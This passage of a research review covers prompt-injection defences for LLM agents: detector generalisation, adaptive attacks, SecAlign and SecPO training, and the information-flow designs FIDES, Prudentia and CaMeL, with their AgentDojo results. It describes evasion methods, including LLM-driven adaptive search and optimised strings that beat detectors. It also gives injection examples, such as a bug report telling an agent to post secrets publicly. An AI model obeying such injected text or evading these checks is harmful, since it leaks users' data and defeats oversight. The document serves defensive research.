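The dataset contains only attacks, so measuring false alarms requires another source of harmless emails. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes using an LLM to remove the injection from each email. This produces matched pairs, but the harmless emails are leftovers from attacks and may not resemble those in a real inbox.

Hashmi and colleagues used the two phases to train a detector on older attacks and test it on newer ones, which is the situation a company faces when its detector has learned from last year's attacks. They scored their models by F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. When they mixed the phases at random, their model predicted which emails would escape detection with an F1 of 0.821. When they trained it on Phase 1 and tested it on Phase 2, the score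 fell to 0.457. For predicting tool calls, it fell from 0.527 to 0.077.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found a similar weakness in fifteen released detectors, using other benchmarks. One detector, PIGuard, had trained on examples from BIPIA, a collection of poisoned emails, tables and code questions. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent with access to email, banking and other tools. Recall on LLMail-Inject probably doesn't predict recall on other benchmarks any better.

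When researchers replayed the attacks on newer LLMs, success rates varied widely with the set-up. In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues reported success rates of 58% against GPT-4o and 47% against GPT-5 mini. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, replayed 22,899 of the Phase 1 attacks on GPT-5 mini inside another agent program, and only 2.8% worked. The two teams used different selections of attacks and different software, and an email written for one assistant may not work on another. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5 mini would fare against someone attacking that program directly.

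### Stronger attackers and newer defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough test of that kind. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences, some against injections and some against jailbreaks. Their most useful automated method was a search in which an LLM proposed attacks, software scored them against the defended system, and the LLM revised the best ones. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

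Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks on AgentDojo, but it let through more than 95% against the adaptive search. Three of the four detectors the researchers tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. The search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers still considered detectors worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

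Prompt Shields and TaskTracker were not among the twelve defences. But *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work on TaskTracker's general approach, in which attackers evaded detectors of task drift by adding a specially optimised string to their injections. Nasr and colleagues also gave their search more help than LLMail-Inject's entrants had, including a detector's confidence score after each attempt. The Nasr results are best read as showing what a well-equipped attacker can achieve, not how often ordinary attacks will succeed.

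Another option is to train the LLM itself to ignore injections. Meta SecAlign is the best-known open model of this type. On AgentDojo, 2% of fixed attacks succeeded against it, compared with 96% of adaptive ones. The success rate was 32% for LLMail-Inject's human-written attacks, which were adaptive when written but did not target this model.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, traced part of the problem to how Meta SecAlign was trained. The training rewards the model for ignoring injections but also penalises it for straying too far from the original model, and the original model obeys injections. SecPO changes the standard of comparison. If π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model gives answer *y* to input *x*, the target is

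π_target(*y* | poisoned input) = π_original(*y* | same input without the injection)

The model should respond as the original model would have without the attack. The team also trained it on much stronger attacks, which another LLM had refined over 240 attempts per example.

They then attacked the result with the search method from *The Attacker Moves Second*, allowing 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 7 of 80 AgentDojo tasks, compared with 63 when the same underlying model had Meta SecAlign's training and 65 when it had neither. The model did about as well as before on ordinary work. But the designers were testing their own defence, and Meta SecAlign had also looked strong until outsiders attacked it. SecPO also depends on the surrounding software to mark which text the model should distrust.

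## Can an agent be kept safe even when an injection gets through?

Persistent attackers can beat most detectors. FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft, instead assumes that the model may be fooled and uses ordinary software to decide which of the LLM's tool calls go ahead. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design in May. Paverd is one of the paper's nine authors, all at Microsoft.

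FIDES uses information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. Each piece of data carries labels for its secrecy and trustworthiness, and these labels determine where the data may go and what it may influence.

### From private training data to agents

Paverd and several of the same colleagues had already applied the technique to privacy in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz et al., 2023). They asked who may see a model's output, given whose data influenced it. If a model has learned from a document that only two people may read, its answers could reveal the contents to anyone else who uses it.

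The safe rule is to show an answer only to people who may read everything that went into it. With an LLM this soon becomes too strict, because one confidential message in a long input restricts every answer, even those that didn't use it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, again including Paverd, proposed a remedy in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). Their method looks for the messages that influenced an answer, has the LLM answer again from those alone, and gives the new answer a label only as strict as those messages require. FIDES could accommodate this method, but its designers left it out for simplicity. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes tracing information from different sources through an LLM as an open research problem.

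### Labels and policies

In FIDES, a secrecy label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and a trust label records whether an attacker could have tampered with it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label in each respect. It is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and its permitted readers are those the two sources have in common:

readers(*x* and *y* together) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

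Microsoft's undated article *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own authority.

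Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. FIDES has two basic ones:

- **Trusted action:** a call with real consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if it rests entirely on trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data out goes ahead only if every recipient may already read that data.

The permitted-flow policy doesn't stop an injection from triggering a call, but it limits what the call can leak. Developers can require both this policy and the trusted-action policy, or accept either. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send an email if the call met either one. A user could then deliberately send a private file to someone new, but an injected instruction couldn't make the agent do so. The researchers also adapted the trusted-action policy to check only where the decision to make the call came from, not where its contents came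 from.

The LLM takes no part in the check, which is what makes the defence deterministic.

### Hiding untrusted text

With labels and checks alone, the agent could do very little. Once the LLM has read a stranger's email, all its later decisions count as untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks every consequential call for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this with its planner, the part of the agent that decides what to show the LLM and which tool calls to pass on.

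When a tool returns untrusted text, the planner stores the text in a variable and shows the LLM only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack, the LLM requests the emails, gets back a name such as "#read_emails_0", and requests a Slack message with that name as its content. The planner substitutes the real text just before sending. Because the LLM chose the call without reading the emails, the choice is still trusted. The planner hides only data that would tighten the label, so the LLM can still read any trusted parts of the same result.

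A summary is harder because an LLM has to read the emails. The planner gives them to a second, isolated LLM that has no tools, and stores the answer in another variable. An injection might make the isolated LLM write an empty summary, but can't make it send anything. Willison proposed this design in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

The main LLM can also open a variable and read the text itself, but it can then no longer make calls that require trusted data.

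### The meeting request

Sometimes the next step depends on what the untrusted text contains. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the planner stores them in a variable.
2. The isolated LLM checks them for a meeting request. The software restricts its output to yes or no.
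3. The main LLM opens that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated LLM extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The main LLM requests the calendar event, passing on the details without seeing them.

The yes or no came from untrusted emails, so a strict trusted-action policy would block step 5. FIDES allows an exception by recording in the label what form an answer can take. An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, which is 1 bit for yes or no and about 1.6 bits for a choice among three listed tasks. An attacker may be able to turn a no into a yes, but can't use that one word to tell the main LLM to forward the mailbox. Free text could contain that instruction, and the main LLM might obey it.

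With this exception, whoever wrote the email can still get a bogus meeting into the calendar, because they influence both the answer and the details. The damage also depends on the action attached to the answer, so even a yes or no can do serious damage if it decides whether to approve a large payment.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, using a fixed style of attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. They compared FIDES with a basic planner, which shows the LLM every tool result in full. Both planners ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

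After the team removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged or that did no real harm, 152 injections had succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. When both had the same checks on, no injections succeeded against either. The hidden variables mainly let the agent get more work done while the checks are on.

The measure of that work is utility, the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes. With GPT-4o and no attack under way, it came out as follows:

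| Setting | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES beat the basic planner with checks by about 8 percentage points on average. The lead grew to 16 points with o1, a reasoning model OpenAI also released in 2024, which handled the variables more reliably. Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility compared with unprotected systems modest, which seems to understate it. FIDES was about 34 points behind a basic planner with no checks when both used GPT-4o, and 23 points behind when both used o1.

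Travel is the exception because many of its tools could run on untrusted data as long as nothing secret leaked. The checks therefore did not hurt the basic planner's performance there, while GPT-4o often made mistakes with the variables. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks depend on what the data contains.

Two features of the test limit what a company can learn from it. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly, an advantage nobody will have with real data. They also tested the planner without restricted outputs, so the results don't show how well the yes-or-no exception works in practice.

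### What the guarantee leaves out

FIDES guarantees that every tool call obeys the policy. Some secrets can leak without breaking it. Suppose a user tells the agent to book a large room if a confidential merger is going ahead, and outsiders can see the room bookings. The booking contains no secret text, but it gives away the answer. FIDES enforces a property known as explicit secrecy. If *g* is the combined effect of a given series of tool calls, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two states of the stored data that look the same to an outsider, then

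*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

The definition holds the series of calls fixed, so it does not cover what an outsider can learn from which calls the agent chose. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property but judged it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call once the agent had read something secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a model agent that leaks information through its choice of calls, even though every call passes the check.

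FIDES also does little to stop an injection from altering what the assistant writes. One AgentDojo injection makes the travel assistant describe a place of the attacker's choosing as "incredibly gorgeous", which involves no forbidden tool call. The Word attack could put false figures into Copilot's reports, a more serious harm of the same kind. FIDES would at least keep the untrusted label on such text, and an application could show that label to the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports similar leftover cases in tests of other designs and treats them as a general limit of information-flow control.

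FIDES depends on its labels being right. Labels that are too strict block legitimate work, and labels that are too loose let an attack pass the system's checks. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could relabel a document as trusted once an injection classifier has cleared it. They warn that this could dilute the guarantee, and it would certainly bring back the weakness of classifiers that FIDES was meant to avoid.

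Some tasks consist of acting on untrusted content. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks most of these tasks on purpose, because its labels don't show whether a bill is genuine or forged.

It also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. In one test, the user asked GPT-4o to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o could see amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions. All the labels were correct, but it decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password.

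### Fewer requests for approval

It may be fairer to compare a protected agent with one that relies on user approval than with an unprotected one. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that real agents usually rely on the user to approve consequential actions, despite the risk of click-fatigue, so they measured how many tasks an agent completes with no approval. Six of the eight authors had worked on FIDES. Paverd is not an author, but the acknowledgements thank him for discussions.

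The team also built a planner, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. Prudentia tells the LLM about the labels and policies so it can plan around them, and makes the LLM justify opening a variable. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

The newest model in the tests was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since superseded. These were the results on AgentDojo:

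| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% |

On this measure, information-flow control seems to make agents more convenient, and Prudentia completes without help most of the tasks that FIDES could finish only with it. But the researchers ran these tests without attacks and assumed that the user would catch any malicious request. If the user vouches for a poisoned email, the agent treats the attacker's instructions like the user's own.

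The extra steps also cost money. With GPT-4o, the average cost per task was 0.4 to 1.1 US cents for the basic planner with checks, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia, depending on the setting.

### CaMeL and the design patterns

Google researchers and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a similar design, CaMeL, two months before FIDES, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). CaMeL's main LLM writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs, and a special interpreter executes it while tracking labels. Untrusted data therefore can't change the plan. FIDES instead plans one step at a time and can open a variable if it accepts the restrictions that follow. CaMeL's approach is awkward when nobody knows in advance what a tool will return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that developers have to document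 the exact format of every tool's results, because the LLM must write code for data it hasn't seen. Paverd also co-wrote *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which describes six simpler ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can never trigger a consequential action. In the strictest pattern, the LLM picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Paverd and his co-authors recommend building agents for specific jobs, because they doubted that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees with current LLMs.

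### Independent tests

Most outside testing has been of CaMeL. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own defence, using GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo. Only 0.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed just 42.5% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 86.0% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's designers had reported a much smaller drop, from 84% to 77%. Differences in the model and in the tools' documentation may explain part of the gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reran CaMeL and found a similar pattern. The policy checks blocked every attack, but task completion fell sharply. With the checks off, one agent, asked to follow a file's instructions, wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file contained, including the attacker's instructions.

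CaMeL did worse on newer benchmarks. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more, CaMeL completed none of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 68.3%. On DTap, a larger benchmark that Du and colleagues ran with GPT-5.4, 28.4% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, not far below the 38.7% for an undefended agent. Some of those attacks probably worked through the descriptions that tell an LLM what each tool does, which both CaMeL and FIDES assume are trustworthy. In DTap's telecom section, restoring the original descriptions cut successful attacks on the researchers' own defence from 6.4% to zero. If that explains CaMeL's result, its weakness was this assumption rather than its checks.

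Researchers have barely tested designs of this kind against attackers who know the defence. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that confidence in FIDES, CaMeL and similar systems rests mainly on fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of evidence that once made detectors look strong. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. The ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. This result is mildly encouraging for the general approach, but it comes from one handwritten attack on a small model, and the test didn't include FIDES.

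### FIDES in Microsoft's products

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that handles bug reports in a public code repository. One report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent may obey and read the file, but FIDES then marks the whole conversation as private and stops the agent from posting publicly unless the user approves.

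GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, also has experimental support, though so far only for selected tools. GitHub's own server can supply the labels. It marks content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted, so it mislabels any attacker's text that gets into a private repository.

Agent Framework's default is riskier because it treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. An attacker's text could then get through as though the developer had written it. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.
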